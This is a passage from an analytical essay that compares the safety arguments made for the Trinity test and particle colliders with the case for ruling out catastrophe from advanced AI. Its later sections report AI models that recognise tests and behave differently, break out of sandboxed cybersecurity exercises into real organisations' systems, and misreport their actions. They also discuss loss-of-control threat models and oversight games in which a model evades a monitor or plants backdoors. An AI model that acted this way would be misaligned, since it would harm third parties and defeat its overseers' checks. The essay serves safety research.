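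He still thought that Compton had probably said it. Compton lived until 1962, and a correction would have been easy. He also had a strong motive to make one, since the story portrayed him as willing to gamble with everybody's life. Kent knew of no such correction, so he inferred that Compton really had regarded a risk of three in a million as roughly the most that the wartime project could justify. Bethe and Kent could both be right, because someone can invent a probability and still mean it as a limit. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it corresponds to

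$$3\times10^{-6} \times 2.3\times10^{9} \approx 7{,}000$$

expected deaths. That is hundreds of times more than Kent thought people would accept for a physics experiment, but a small number beside the deaths in a war that was killing millions every year.

Buck's article caused no controversy that Kent could find. In November 1975, Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist at the University of Illinois Medical Center, cited the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Dudley described a chain reaction that would burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans and melt the planet to its core. He wanted somebody to repeat the old calculations on a modern computer.

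Bethe replied in the same magazine that ignition was impossible. He also opposed nuclear war, but he thought there were enough good arguments against it without adding a false one. According to Inside Science, Dudley then accepted some of the criticism and proposed other possible runaway reactions, including fusion of ordinary hydrogen in the sea. The editor closed the correspondence by pointing out that this reaction needs temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun.

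The US Department of Energy also asked for a reassessment. Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore laboratory, answered in a classified letter that "extremely conservative calculations" had shown ignition of the air or sea to be "completely impossible". He declined to address what he called Dudley's confusion about several other parts of physics. Dudley's request still seems to have had an effect, since Wellerstein connects it with Weaver and Wood's 1979 study, which came from Batzel's laboratory. The experts thought Dudley's physics was poor, but he was right that the calculation was worth checking again.

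### The collider panels

Collider laboratories could not privately settle whether their experiments might cause a catastrophe, because newspapers had already reported on the question. They appointed panels made up mostly of particle and nuclear physicists.

| Review | Authors | Connection with the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, 1999 | Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss, Wilczek | Busza and Sandweiss worked on RHIC experiments |
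| CERN theorists, 1999 | Dar, De Rújula, Heinz | CERN was building the LHC, which faced the same question about strangelets |
| The 2003 report | Blaizot, Iliopoulos, Madsen, Ross, Sonderegger, Specht | one of the six was a CERN physicist |
| The 2008 review | Ellis, Giudice, Mangano, Tkachev, Wiedemann | CERN's theory division |
| Scientific Policy Committee, 2008 | Braun-Munzinger, Cavalli-Sforza, 't Hooft, Webber, Zwirner | outside advisers to CERN, though Braun-Munzinger had a leading role in an LHC experiment |

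The legal scholar Eric Johnson has examined these connections most closely. He overstates the problem when he writes that three of the four Brookhaven authors were experimental physicists who planned to use RHIC, since two of the four, Jaffe and Wilczek, were theorists. It is also hard to see how Brookhaven could have left Jaffe out, because he had written some of the basic theory of strange matter. CERN described the 2003 panel as independent despite its one insider, but did not describe the 2008 panel that way. A later version of the 2008 review dropped Tkachev's CERN affiliation.

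For the LHC, the CERN Council formally had to be satisfied. Each of the 20 member states had one vote on the Council, which takes scientific advice from the Scientific Policy Committee. Mangano, a member of the 2008 panel, wrote the paper on black holes with Giddings, who was not on CERN's staff but had already secured a visiting position there. They gave the paper to the panel before publishing it, and the panel relied on it for most of its case on black holes. The committee received the paper and the panel's report in May 2008. One of the committee's five reviewers, Gerard 't Hooft, had a Nobel Prize for work on particle theory, so the review was at least competent.

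The public saw the papers only in June, less than three months before the first beam, so outside specialists could not object until CERN's own bodies had approved the argument. By then Robert Aymar, CERN's director general, was saying that the laboratory had "fulfilled every safety and environmental evaluation necessary", as Physics World's *CERN hopes LHC report will dispel doomsday fears* (2008) reports. No outside regulator had rules for this kind of danger, so CERN itself decided which evaluations were necessary.

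The wording also became firmer at each stage. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance", Ellis and colleagues found "no conceivable danger", and the committee said "any possibility" of danger was excluded and called the review a proof. Johnson summarises the sequence as insignificant, inconceivable, impossible, although nobody had added evidence at any stage. He also wrongly accuses the committee of misdescribing the work by mentioning the Sun. He says Giddings and Mangano relied on white dwarfs and neutron stars, but they also used the Sun to rule out dangerous black holes that carry an electric charge.

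Two professional bodies, the UK's Institute of Physics and the particle physics division of the American Physical Society, then endorsed the 2008 review. CERN was guarded with its critics. Otto Rössler, a German chaos theorist, had calculated that the world might end a little over five years after the first full-energy collisions. CERN arranged for Hermann Nicolai, a director at a Max Planck institute for gravitational physics, to comment instead of answering Rössler itself, and posted Nicolai's dismissal on a website about CERN's environmental record.

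### Candour and insiders

Francesco Calogero, a theoretical physicist in Rome, had complained in 2000 about the physicists' attitude. He had been secretary general of the Pugwash Conferences, which bring scientists together to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons, and had accepted the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize on their behalf. The RHIC reports sometimes seemed to him biased towards calming people down. Johnson quotes him as saying that many colleagues, including friends, seemed "more concerned with the public relations impact" of what they said than with complete objectivity. Calogero thanked several colleagues in his article without naming them, apparently to spare them from being associated with his views. He also suggested the two-team review that Ord and colleagues later recommended.

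CERN officials provide some support for his complaint. In 2007 its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* that staff had instructions to say that the probability of disaster was zero, not that it was very small. Johnson also describes how Ellis approached Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who had put the risk from the LHC at no more than one in 50 million. Rees gave him a statement saying that he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. Ellis told colleagues he was keeping the statement in case the issue came up again.

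Engelen explained the instruction by saying that quantum mechanics gives a pen a tiny probability of falling through a table, but nobody has ever seen it happen, and the public may be alarmed to hear that a probability is not exactly zero. Johnson replies that no critic had based a case on this sort of probability, which applies equally to colliders, pens and cigarettes. The critics were asking whether the laws of physics might make the LHC in particular dangerous, and the pen example doesn't help answer that question.

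Physicists also had reason to fear bad publicity. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a larger machine than the LHC, after spending $2 billion on it, and many of its physicists lost their jobs. Mangano said in 2008 that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". This helps explain the caution about public statements, but it also means the people judging the danger expected to suffer if they reported any.

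Johnson develops this into a general case against relying on insiders. He argues that a drug company would cause a scandal if it based its safety claims on the word of five employees, who relied on a paper by one of them and a future visitor to the company. He also considers what would happen to a particle physicist who voiced private doubts. If the machine ran safely, the physicist would be ridiculed. If the protest stopped the machine, nobody would ever learn whether it had been justified, and colleagues would blame the physicist for ruining the field. If the world ended, the physicist would gain nothing from having been right. Silence was the better choice in every case, so the lack of dissent among particle physicists is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

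Defenders of expert review can reply that physicists did dissent. Giddings helped to overturn the 1999 claim that no foreseeable collider could make black holes, and Unruh questioned black hole evaporation in print. Kent found the mistakes in the RHIC papers, and the Brookhaven group corrected its own and thanked him. Defenders can also say that physicists share any risk they create. Johnson answers that physicists are suspected only of tolerating a higher risk than other people would, not of wanting to destroy the planet. The RHIC physicists had called a very weak bound comfortable before they withdrew the remark.

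Independent review is also of limited value when the reviewers share the insiders' assumptions. Calogero had no stake in RHIC and was looking for weak points, yet he agreed that "simple, hence quite reliable" calculations definitely excluded black holes. He made the same assumption about gravity as the insiders, and a year later new theory undermined it for the LHC. A completely independent panel in 1999 might well have made the same mistake.

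The physicist Brian Cox defended the LHC by saying that there comes a time when it is worth accepting the views of experts. For calculations this specialised, there was no real alternative to relying on experts with ties to CERN, since about half the world's particle physicists used it and most of the others knew people who did. But that doesn't justify asking Mangano to serve on the panel that assessed his own paper. The paper's argument relied mainly on white dwarfs, so CERN could have asked astronomers who study them, few of whom had anything to gain from a collider.

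### In court

Opponents of the LHC went to court in at least four places. No court stopped the machine, and none of the decisions depended on whether the physics was right.

| Court | What the plaintiffs wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich | an order against CERN | dismissed, because a treaty gives CERN immunity in Switzerland |
| European Court of Human Rights, Strasbourg | emergency measures to halt the start-up | refused by email on 29 August 2008, without reasons |
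| US federal court, Hawaii | a halt until the US government had studied the environmental effects | dismissed for lack of jurisdiction in September 2008; upheld on appeal in August 2010 |
| German Federal Constitutional Court | an order that Germany use its CERN membership to prevent full-power operation | refused in February 2010 |

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho brought the Hawaii case without a lawyer. They argued that American money and equipment made the LHC a major federal action, so the law required US agencies to study its environmental effects. Judge Helen Gillmor found the American share too small for the law to apply. Even if the plaintiffs had won, the government would only have had to write the study. Johnson praises Gillmor for taking them seriously. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but considered it a matter for politics.

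The appeals court was less sympathetic, holding that a speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner the right to sue. It added that the US government had no control over CERN, so the lack of an American study could not be the cause of the destruction of the Earth that he feared.

The German judges engaged most closely with the science. They ruled that someone who predicts a catastrophe has to give a coherent account of how the experiment would cause it, and that a general distrust of physical laws is not enough. They held that this duty applies however large the alleged damage, because otherwise anyone could block any research by inventing a terrible enough warning. The ruling sets out what a plaintiff must bring to court but leaves open what a judge should do with an objection as detailed as Plaga's.

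Johnson thinks that courts should hear such cases, and he found an American precedent for stopping an activity just because it is dangerous. In 1946 a federal appeals court heard a case about a coal mine that was removing the pillars of coal under a mountainside above a railway. A landslide was unlikely to hit a train, but the judges sided with the railway and wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, this would forbid almost everything, since nearly every activity has some chance of killing someone. It is also hard to reconcile with the German ruling, in which the court refused to accept the scale of a disaster as a substitute for evidence.

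A judge cannot check the physics, and almost every qualified witness has a stake in the result. Johnson therefore proposes that judges investigate how likely the experts are to be wrong. They would look for weaknesses in the theory, errors in the scientific work, self-deception, and the influence of money or careers. Lawyers could demand internal documents and question physicists under oath about any doubts they had kept to themselves. In his later work, Johnson adds that simple arguments deserve more trust because a long chain of reasoning leaves more room for convenient choices.

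He also suggests comparing what experts say about their own field with what they say about others. His example is the physicist Lisa Randall, who called the risk of dangerous black holes "essentially nonexistent". When she wrote about the financial crisis, she warned that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest, and that unlikely events need attention if their effects are large enough. Randall noticed the tension and admitted that she did not quite know how to resolve it. Both views can be consistent, since particle physics has a much better record of prediction than finance, but a judge could reasonably ask her to explain the difference.

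These methods would help a court judge whether a safety argument is likely to contain a mistake, but not how probable a disaster is if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues could not supply that probability either. Johnson did not say whether a court should have stopped the LHC.

### Theory, nature's record and trust

The arguments that convinced physicists often differed from the ones they gave the public. Specialists mostly relied on settled theory. The Manhattan Project's official history, which Wellerstein quotes, says that "science and common sense" ruled out igniting the air, and describes the electrical forces between nuclei as among the best understood phenomena in physics. The RHIC review likewise gave most weight to the theoretical reasons that dangerous strangelets should not exist. In August 2008, two months after CERN published its astronomical evidence, Ellis asked an audience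 of CERN physicists whether any of them thought microscopic black holes would be stable. According to Johnson, he then reminded them that they expected the holes to decay because of Hawking radiation.

When addressing the public, the laboratories emphasised that similar collisions had already happened in nature, "and the planet still exists", as Ellis and colleagues put it. Anyone can follow this argument without knowing quantum theory. But it doesn't cover neutral black holes that fail to evaporate. The evidence from white dwarfs does, but it is much harder to explain in a sentence. Even the Manhattan Project's secret history briefly used an argument from nature, noting that matter in the observable universe is generally stable.

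Whichever kind of argument was used, someone with the authority to approve the work had to accept it, and those people had to rely on experts they trusted. Compton relied on Oppenheimer's group, and the CERN Council on its Scientific Policy Committee. A critic's standing therefore mattered. A paper by Unruh and Schützhold, which did not mention the LHC, put pressure on CERN to find a safety argument that did not need Hawking radiation. Rössler, who had published more than 300 papers in other fields, predicted the end of the world and received two informal notes on a website. The difference in response was probably a fair judgement of their physics, but it also means that a correct objection from someone without standing could have had trouble getting a hearing.

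The public did not have to be convinced. Ellis told his CERN audience about an opinion poll in which most people thought the LHC was not worth the risk. He said the best way to end the argument was to get the machine working, and that within a few weeks everyone would know the safety review was right. Johnson objected that a few uneventful weeks would not show that, because in the scenarios Giddings and Mangano had studied, a black hole could grow unnoticed inside the Earth for thousands of years.

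## Whether AI meets the conditions these arguments relied on

Whoever made them, the physicists' arguments could succeed only because bombs and colliders had certain features. Six of these helped:

1. Physicists could specify how the catastrophe would happen, for example by nitrogen nuclei fusing in hot air.
2. They had a well-tested theory that put numbers on the process.
3. They could limit an important quantity even on worst-case assumptions, as geometry limited the nitrogen cross section.
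4. Nature had already run harsher trials and left a record of the results.
5. The hazard did not react to a test. Nitrogen nuclei collide in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them.
6. Somebody had to make one decision about a machine with a fixed design.

None of the arguments needed all six conditions. Konopinski and his colleagues had no natural record of air at the temperatures they considered, and the cosmic-ray argument works without a specified mechanism. An AI developer would therefore need to meet only enough of the conditions to complete one argument.

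The developer would have to rule out two main kinds of catastrophe. One is people using an AI system to kill on a vast scale, for example with a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it.

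### A specified mechanism

The German court that heard the LHC case wanted a coherent account of how the disaster would happen, and people who fear AI can come closer to giving one than the LHC's opponents could. For biological weapons, the mechanism is fairly specific. Someone with little training tries to make a known pathogen, and an AI system helps with the steps at which they would otherwise fail. Loss of control is harder to picture, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into parts. An AI system would need certain abilities, a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and a setting that allowed it to, such as one with access to critical infrastructure. Nobody has ever observed a strangelet, but researchers have observed early versions of some of these parts in real AI systems.

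But listing what a loss of control would require isn't enough to rule it out. Casper and colleagues note that it could involve one AI system or many, and could be accidental or intended. Bengio and colleagues count the lack of detailed models of how harm would come about among the main gaps in the evidence. Physicists could cover every fire in air with one argument because all of them would obey the same energy balance. An AI system pursuing a goal might switch to a different route if someone blocked the first, so a safety argument would have to cover every route the system could find, including those its developers had missed. The Los Alamos physicists admitted a similar gap when they wrote that "some other less simple mode of burning" might exist. Their argument still covered the main reactions, whereas unforeseen routes are most of the problem when a system is cleverer than its developers.

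The same vagueness makes a confident prediction of disaster hard to defend.

### Settled quantitative theory

The best candidate for a quantitative theory of AI is the scaling law. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and their average error falls smoothly as developers use more computing power to train them:

$$L(C) \approx L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}.$$

Here $L$ is the error and $C$ is the amount of computing. Developers find the other three numbers by fitting the curve to small models, and can then predict the error of a much larger model before training it. The relationship has held over many orders of magnitude, a wider range than many engineering rules cover.

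The danger depends on which abilities appear as prediction error falls and what the system does with them, and the scaling law predicts neither. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a simple game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent went to the old location instead of to the coin. An agent that had learned to go to the coin and one that had learned to go to that location would have scored equally well in training, so the score could not show which one the researchers had trained.

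Theory is weakest on loss of control, where the stakes are highest. Casper and colleagues call the assessment of this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", and Bengio and colleagues find too little evidence to determine how the abilities and tendencies of today's AI systems would scale up to it. Physicists could calculate what nitrogen would do at temperatures nobody had produced, because they had good reason to think that the same laws applied at those temperatures. AI researchers can fit a curve to existing models, but a good fit is a much weaker reason to trust a prediction about a very different model.

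### A worst-case limit

Companies in some industries, such as aerospace and nuclear power, prepare safety cases, which Bengio and colleagues define as structured arguments, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) draws on those industries' experience to rethink safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day.

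The simplest kind is an inability argument, which is the nearest equivalent of the claim that no bomb could heat enough air. Its defender tries to show that

$$A_{\max} < R_{\min},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the most the system could do, however anyone modified or used it, and $R_{\min}$ is the least that a catastrophe requires. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the steps. A red team, whose job is to look for ways to do harm, lists strategies for causing a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system unable to do them could not carry out the strategies either. The developer trains the system to do the proxy tasks, and it still fails.

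The argument has demanding premises. Training must reliably bring out whatever ability the system has, the system must stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it, and the red team must be about as good as the system and its users at thinking of harmful strategies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such an argument for a system of that time, with capability "red lines" that the system must not cross, but doesn't claim that the sketch would be sufficient.

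OpenAI put much of this into practice before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model was open-weight, so anyone could download it and train it further. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They trained it to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further in biology and computer hacking. They used OpenAI's most effective methods and assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing.

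The retrained model scored one point higher than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the threshold in biology or hacking.

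This was a deliberate exaggeration of the danger, like the 2-barn cross section, and it was good evidence for that model at that time. But the Los Alamos physicists chose a value above anything the real cross section was likely to be, whereas Wallace and colleagues measured the greatest ability their own methods could bring out, and other people's methods might bring out more. Casper and colleagues make the general point that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. An inability argument needs an upper bound. The threshold for dangerous ability is also uncertain, because experts have to judge how much help counts as "meaningful", and no calculation gives the least help that would make a weapon possible.

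These conditions don't matter for a weak enough system. We can tell without an experiment that a chess program can't help anyone make a virus. But the margin of safety shrinks as systems improve, and for some dangers developers can no longer show that there is one. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. By July 2026, some developers also no longer ruled out a "high" level of risk from hacking, according to Casper and colleagues.

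By 1961 bombs had become about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, which used up much of the safety margin that came from their limited size. The atmosphere was still safe because the energy balance held for a bomb of any size. AI developers also have an argument based on size, but they have no equivalent of the energy balance that would still apply once systems grow too large for that argument.

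Developers who cannot show that a system is incapable of serious harm have to make a different argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts a system that is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used" with one that is capable but restricted. A developer might also argue that a capable system has no tendency to cause harm. Because that claim is about behaviour, the evidence for it has to come from observing the system in earlier use or in tests.

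### A record of harsher trials

At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to Bengio and colleagues, and some have tried hard to misuse them, but no catastrophe has followed. This record also covers models without working safeguards, because people can strip the safeguards out of open-weight models, which are only 3 to 12 months behind the most capable models by the estimates Casper and colleagues cite. If a new system is no more capable than those already in wide use, this record is useful evidence, and relying on it requires less extrapolation than using iron nuclei to draw conclusions about gold.

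The record of earlier AI models is less reassuring about a more capable system than cosmic rays were about colliders. Many cosmic rays were more energetic than anything in a collider, but earlier AI models are weaker than their successors. Milder trials can still be reassuring when theory predicts that the danger falls as the trials get harsher. RHIC's reviewers had such a theory, which predicted that strangelets should have appeared more readily at older, less energetic machines. The danger from AI is expected to rise with capability, because the feared outcomes require more ability.

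The cosmic-ray argument also assumed that any destruction would be visible. A completed AI catastrophe would be hard to miss, but its early stages might go unnoticed. In August 2026, Anthropic found that an early version of one of its Claude models had broken into an outside organisation's systems in January. Anthropic had missed the break-in when it searched about 141,000 transcripts earlier.

The history of human intelligence is another possible record. About 100 billion people have lived, many of them brilliant and some malicious, and none has destroyed humanity or taken permanent control of it. Large companies and states combine the abilities of thousands of people, and other people can usually restrain them. If general intelligence alone led to catastrophe, it probably would have done so by now.

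But the differences between people are small. Everyone thinks at roughly the same speed, needs other people's cooperation, eventually dies, and cannot make copies of themselves. Human history therefore includes no case of a mind far more capable than all the others. The closest comparison is between species, and it is alarming. Humans are much more intelligent than other animals and have driven many species to extinction, mostly without intending to. Observer selection matters here too, because only the dominant species can study this record and find it reassuring.

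### A hazard that may recognise a test

If an AI model can tell a test from real use, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the difference. They gave each model 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked a few questions about each, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. The chance that a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation was between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model. Guessing would give 0.5.

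In the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic families, the newest model always scored highest. Anthropic's lowest scorer was also smaller than its other models, so time alone doesn't explain the improvement. Because Li and colleagues asked the models directly, they treat their figures as an upper limit on what models notice without prompting, but that holds only if the models answered honestly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers using only a model's internal activity could separate tests from real use in every model studied, whatever its size or architecture. This result doesn't depend on honest answers.

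Models have sometimes behaved differently because they recognised a test. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Casper and colleagues describe a test of a Claude 4.6 model by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded the results could not offer reliable evidence of alignment.

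One response is to make tests look like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the rates with those after release. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

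The method was much better than the usual one at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the kinds of forbidden content that a conventional set of difficult prompts also covered, the new method was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, little better than chance. The new method's simulated conversations were also much harder to recognise as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts, it classified 98.9 to 100% of conventional tests as tests, and 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

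Even a test that a model can easily recognize may be informative. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between cases where the task itself makes the model suspect a test and cases where the surroundings do. If a model meets the same odd tasks in real use, it should be just as suspicious there, so the test is still representative.

So AI can come close to meeting this condition for common, minor misbehaviour. Even there, the predictions could be badly wrong. One model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 conversations for their newest release, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For that release, assuming no change from the previous model was about as accurate overall as their predictions.

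Rare disasters are even harder to rule out, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. A new ability may also create dangers that the model would have no occasion to show in old conversations.

### The 2026 incidents

In 2026 some AI models got out of their test environments. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated one. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases involving Claude models, and the company later found the January break-in as well. All four of Anthropic's cases happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the model that the exercise was a simulation with no internet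 access. A configuration mistake had left the model connected to the internet, and in each case it broke into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic first explained the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept describing the real internet as part of the simulation. In September it decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers showed a fresh copy of one model the clues that the original had met while working out where it was, one at a time. The copy interpreted 66% of them as signs of the real internet, compared with 31% for the original during the incident. Stronger evidence that the environment was real hardly changed another model's behavior until the evidence was unambiguous.

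These were not attempts to escape human control. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the exercise, and no attempt to hide what had happened. But the company's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, which is more worrying for a safety argument.

Those checks did not clearly distinguish two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. During development, Anthropic trained one version with extra exercises in respecting limits and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

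After the incidents, Anthropic recreated the situation in an actual simulation. Across 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, and two newer models did so 31% and 33% of the time. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a neutral test would give. The newer models acted harmfully only when they stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The runs therefore don't show what those models would do if they believed their surroundings were real.

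Here the models treated real use as a test and behaved badly, whereas much of the concern about test recognition has been that a model might behave well in tests and badly in real use. In both cases, people can't tell from a model's behaviour in tests how it will act elsewhere. Not every incident depended on a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions there.

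Physicists could check their arguments safely by calculation. With AI, the most convincing test is to let the model act on real systems, but Williams and colleagues point out that this could cause the very harm the test is meant to predict. They instead had another AI model imitate those systems, with access to the original code and records. A GPT-5.4 model then tried to tell real sessions from imitated ones, shown one of each, and chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. That is impressive for ordinary programming work, but nobody has real sessions of an attempted takeover to imitate.

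### One design and one decision

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, stay fixed until someone changes them, so a developer can write a safety case for one version in one stated use and write a new one when the version or the use changes. Publishing the weights is also a single irreversible decision, much like the decision to run the Trinity test. Colliders change too, since CERN raised the LHC's energy in stages and a 100 TeV machine would need a new analysis.

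However, a system can change even when its model's weights are fixed. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes adding the same surrounding software to different models. On one measure, the software raised one model's score to the maximum and left another's unchanged. Users also give models tools, memory and other AI systems in combinations that the developer never tested. Release is also only one of several decisions, and a safety case that began at release would not have covered the 2026 incidents, which happened during testing.

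Then there is the next model. Suppose each new model has a chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. After $n$ models, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If the chance $p$ that a release causes a catastrophe is one in 1,000 and companies release 50 models between them, the total chance is about 5%. Dar and colleagues could give one bound for RHIC's whole ten-year run because the collider would operate in much the same way throughout. With AI, $p$ probably rises as models become more capable. A model that does no harm settles the question only for models like it, just as the Trinity test settled only whether similar bombs would ignite the air, and developers are already working on more capable models.

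### A present model and a much stronger successor

A hypothetical developer wants to rule out one form of loss of control, in which a model copies itself to outside computers and runs there for a year against the developer's wishes. The developer's current model can do work without help that would take a skilled programmer a day, which is not far from what systems now in use can do. Its planned successor could work alone for months and would be better than the developer's staff at hacking and research.

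| Claim in the safety case | Present model | Much stronger successor |
|---|---|---|
| The red team has listed every route the model could take | plausible, because the red team is at least as resourceful as the model | doubtful, because the model is more resourceful than the red team |
| The model cannot complete some necessary step | probably true: it cannot keep copies running undetected for long | false |
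| Training brings out the model's real ability | plausible, with a margin for better methods | no longer matters, because the model passes |
| The model would not try | the case doesn't need this | the case depends on this |

For the present model, the developer would train a copy to do the hardest step, keeping itself running undetected, and see whether it failed. If it failed all 300 attempts, the developer could be 95% confident that its success rate was below 1%. That wouldn't be enough by itself, because a model in wide use might have a million opportunities, and a 1% success rate would then mean 10,000 escapes. The developer would also need to know why it failed. If it lost track of what it was doing after a day or two every time, that would be a good reason to think more attempts wouldn't help. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that loss of control would require a model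 to combine several abilities over long periods in real environments, and judged that the systems of the time could not do this. This kind of argument is respectable, but it stops applying when someone retrains the model or gives it better tools.

The successor can do every step, so the developer has to show that it wouldn't try. Suppose people at the company think there is a 10% chance that it would, given a real opportunity. Call this possibility $B$. They run a long series of tests, and the model behaves perfectly. If a well-behaved model always passes, the chance that remains is

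$$P(B\mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(B)\,P(\text{pass}\mid B)}{P(B)\,P(\text{pass}\mid B) + 1 - P(B)}.$$

If the model can't recognise the tests, they might catch a dangerous model 99% of the time, so that $P(\text{pass}\mid B)$ is 0.01. Passing them all then lowers the chance of $B$ from 10% to about 0.1%. But if there is a 90% chance that a dangerous model would recognise all the tests and behave well until they were over, $P(\text{pass}\mid B)$ is about 0.9, and passing them all lowers the chance of $B$ only from 10% to about 9%. Running more tests of the same kind would barely change this.

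More realistic tests would help. To get the chance of $B$ below 1%, the developer would have to cut the chance of recognition from 90% to about 8%. OpenAI's simulated conversations came fairly close to that level, but they copied ordinary use, in which a model rarely has an opportunity to escape.

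## What follows for decisions about advanced AI

The developer in that example could estimate its model's chance of escaping only by guessing some of the inputs. In May 2025 Max Tegmark called for such estimates from real companies. He said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) that every company working towards superintelligence must calculate its Compton constant, the probability of losing control of the system, much as physicists had done calculations before the Trinity test. He thought that a figure agreed by several companies would create the "political will" for global safety rules. He said he had done such a calculation himself and got 90%.

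### The calculation behind the 90%

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), Tegmark and three students at MIT had recently examined a common proposal for controlling AI systems that are cleverer than people. In this proposal, a trusted AI system supervises a somewhat stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger system becomes the trusted one and supervises a stronger system still.

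They model supervision as a game between a Guard and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo score, the rating that chess players use, and the Guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}},$$

where $E_G$ and $E_H$ are the two scores. Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. A model's skill at a game depends on its general ability. It stays flat until the model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line until there is nothing left to learn.

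Engels and colleagues had language models play four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge chooses between two models arguing for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model hides malicious behaviour in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the result.

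In every game except Backdoor Code, general ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini. In Backdoor Code, more capable models did better as the Houdini only because more of their backdoors worked, and those working backdoors were no harder to spot.

A chain of supervision succeeds only if every step does, but smaller steps are easier. Suppose that skill as a Guard and skill as a Houdini both rise point for point with general ability, that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini, and that the final system is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. Supervising that system directly succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, the Guard has a 76% chance at each step and a 33% chance of winning all four. Without the 400-point advantage, adding steps doesn't help, and the best available chance is 1%.

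Engels and colleagues then used the results of the four games to calculate the chance of success when the number of steps is optimal and the final system is 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

| Game | Supervision succeeds | Supervision fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

The failure rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames are the closest figures here to Tegmark's 90%, but they are not probabilities of losing control of a real system. Engels and colleagues leave estimating those probabilities to future work with more realistic games.

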